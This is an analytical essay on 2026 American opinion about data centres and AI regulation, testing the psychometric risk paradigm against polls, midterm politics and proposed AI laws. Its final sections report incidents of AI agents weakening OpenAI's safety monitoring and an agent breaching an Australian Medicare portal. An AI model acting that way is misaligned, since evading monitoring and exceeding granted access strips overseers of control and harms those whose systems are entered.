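These towns are not typical, since residents who disliked a project had often organised to get the question on the ballot, but wider polls point the same way. In the national CBS News exit poll, 76 percent opposed a data centre in their community, including 87 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that in October, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

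### Do dread and novelty explain the opposition?

The psychometric paradigm was built to explain why people resist nuclear power stations, so data centres are a good test of it. They score low on the most important part of dread risk, because hardly anyone expects a data centre to explode or poison a city. Yet Gallup found in May 2026 that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, while 53 percent opposed a nuclear plant in its 2026 energy survey. If dread determined these answers, more people should have opposed the nuclear plant than the data centre.

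Dread of AI may contribute to opposition to data centres, but a Stockton University poll in New Jersey makes it unlikely to be the main cause. Voters split 40 to 40 percent on data centres nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. An AI that escaped human control would be equally dangerous wherever its computers were, so fear of AI should depend little on distance, unlike concerns about noise, land use and pressure on local power and water supplies.

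In the TrueDot survey, the leading worry about data centres was higher electricity bills, at 23 percent. Harms from AI and strain on the power grid each got 15 percent, and water use got 13 percent. In Texas, 76 percent of voters expected a new local data centre to raise their own bill. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs and local control among the voters' concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had fought for years before the issue reached national politics.

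Electricity bills became a campaign issue before the 2026 midterms. Abigail Spanberger won Virginia's 2025 governor's race after calling for data centres to "pay their fair share" for electricity, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*.

Novelty explains little of the opposition to data centres, because they are not new, and Ohio already has more than 200. *Reason* describes them as practically a non-issue as late as 2025, so the rapid rise in opposition followed the building boom and the bills. The share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment also rose from 41 to 53 percent in a year, according to AP-NORC polling that Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*.

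Two parts of dread risk do fit, namely lack of control and an unfair split between those who bear the harm and those who benefit. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a *Newsweek* event that voters were not angry about any specific use of AI but felt that the world was "less and less in their control". In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some suspected the buildings would be used to spy on them. When moderators explained that data centres support services such as GPS and Netflix, some replied that those already worked fine and asked why more centres were needed. They saw harm to themselves and a benefit to somebody else. Friedman's 2017 survey found that perceived unfairness was a better guide than worry to where Americans wanted federal money spent, and it seems a better guide here too.

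A vote against a data centre is weak evidence of support for AI safety measures, even though it can slow AI down. After the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary moratoria could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American data centre capacity. But a company that moves its project to a friendlier state does not have to test its models more carefully. Democrats could also satisfy many of these voters by making data centres pay for their own power, without passing any rules about what AI may do.

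### The case against safety measures

The most common objection to proposals to slow AI down is that China would overtake the United States. In September 2026, leaders of the major American AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. Trump responded that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China, and added "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 60 percent of voters thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers.

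An American slowdown could be popular and still hand China the lead, so public belief does not rebut the argument about China. Supporters have a better reply, which is that the companies asking for a slowdown would lose the most if a rival overtook them. Some safety rules also need not slow development. In the same week, security researchers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI and reach many of its algorithmic secrets. A rule that forced companies to protect such secrets would help the United States keep its lead.

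Opponents also warn that safety rules will be costly and give politicians too much power. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, ran an advertisement in Kansas warning that politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate AI "for their benefit". Nick Penniman of Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform, suspects that the industry is not serious when it says it is open to regulation, and paraphrased its message as "set rules for us, but don't really". He wants product liability rules and an agency that evaluates AI systems before release. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said existing liability law could handle some specific harms but not an existential risk. Courts can award damages only after harm has happened, and nobody would be left to bring a case after an extinction.

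The cost argument against regulation is strongest when applied to fifty sets of state rules, since a company that has to run similar tests for several states pays more without making its model much safer. The industry wants a federal law that overrides state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws, which *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* describes as a challenge to voters in both Republican and Democratic states, from California to South Dakota.

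The Democratic victory upended Republican plans to override state AI laws, according to *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026). The dispute continues over whether federal law should be a ceiling that states cannot exceed or a floor that they can. In November, Representative Lori Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on advanced AI. The revised bill sets a floor and adds recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a category of catastrophic risk. In the same weeks, California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A floor protects proposals like California's, but it leaves companies with the differing state rules they complain about.

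Tougher oversight may lead companies to promise less on safety until a law requires them to do more. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more investigations by Congress and advises its clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most drastic proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would ban AI that far surpasses humans, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

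The precursor traits attracted the main criticism. A November article in Reason argued that the bill would criminalise AI systems that people already use. If so, people would notice the loss, much as drivers noticed Canada's fuel charge and turned against it. Supporters can reply that a ban that begins only once superintelligence exists might be impossible to enforce. That is a good reason for the ban to begin earlier, but it does not show that the ban has to cover today's systems.

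In November, Casar described a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would not affect the chatbots people use, but it would be harder to enforce, because AI already does a growing share of the research at AI companies and regulators would have to decide how much AI help counts as self-improvement. Sanders has kept to the broader approach. In early December he called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban.

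Democrats are unlikely to unite behind either version. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party to divide because very different kinds of Democrat won. Even a united party would need Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Hashim expects a less sweeping law in early 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models.

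### Did the incidents of 2026 act as signals?

The psychometric paradigm predicts that an AI mishap with few victims could have large political effects if people read it as a warning. Several incidents in 2026 looked like possible examples. By mid-October, according to *Fortune*, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most from May or June. Later that month, ABC News reported two more, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring.

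American public opinion barely changed in response to these incidents. Almost the same share of Americans thought AI was moving too fast in Pew's February survey as in AP-NORC's late September one, although some of the incidents had come to light in between. In surveys taken shortly before and after the election, 1 to 3 percent of people named AI or data centres as the main issue in their vote, and the most common worry about data centres was higher electricity bills. None of these polls included a question about the incidents, so some people may have become more alarmed without changing their answer about the pace of development.

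Politicians' positions on AI shifted more. In mid-September, Trump was calling concern about AI a conspiracy. By 9 October, the White House had announced a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting, the force ordered work on a system for reporting AI incidents. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee that handles much technology legislation, backed a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

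Incident reports, kill switches and emergency shutdowns are remedies for AI agents that escape control, and would not lower anyone's electricity bill. This suggests that the incidents, or the fear of worse ones, influenced the officials who write the rules more than they influenced voters. But warnings from company leaders came in the same weeks and pointed to the same remedies, so the incidents may be only part of the explanation.

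In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By November, the government was planning tighter controls on AI, according to the Australian technology magazine *Information Age*.

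The strong political response to a breach with minor effects fits the idea of a signal event. The three months of silence may have provoked the reaction as much as the breach did, because the delay suggested that a foreign company could enter a government system and decide for itself when to mention it. After Three Mile Island, the American regulator changed its rules for every plant, whereas Australia's controls were still a plan in November. The ministers' response also does not show whether ordinary Australians had become more afraid of AI.
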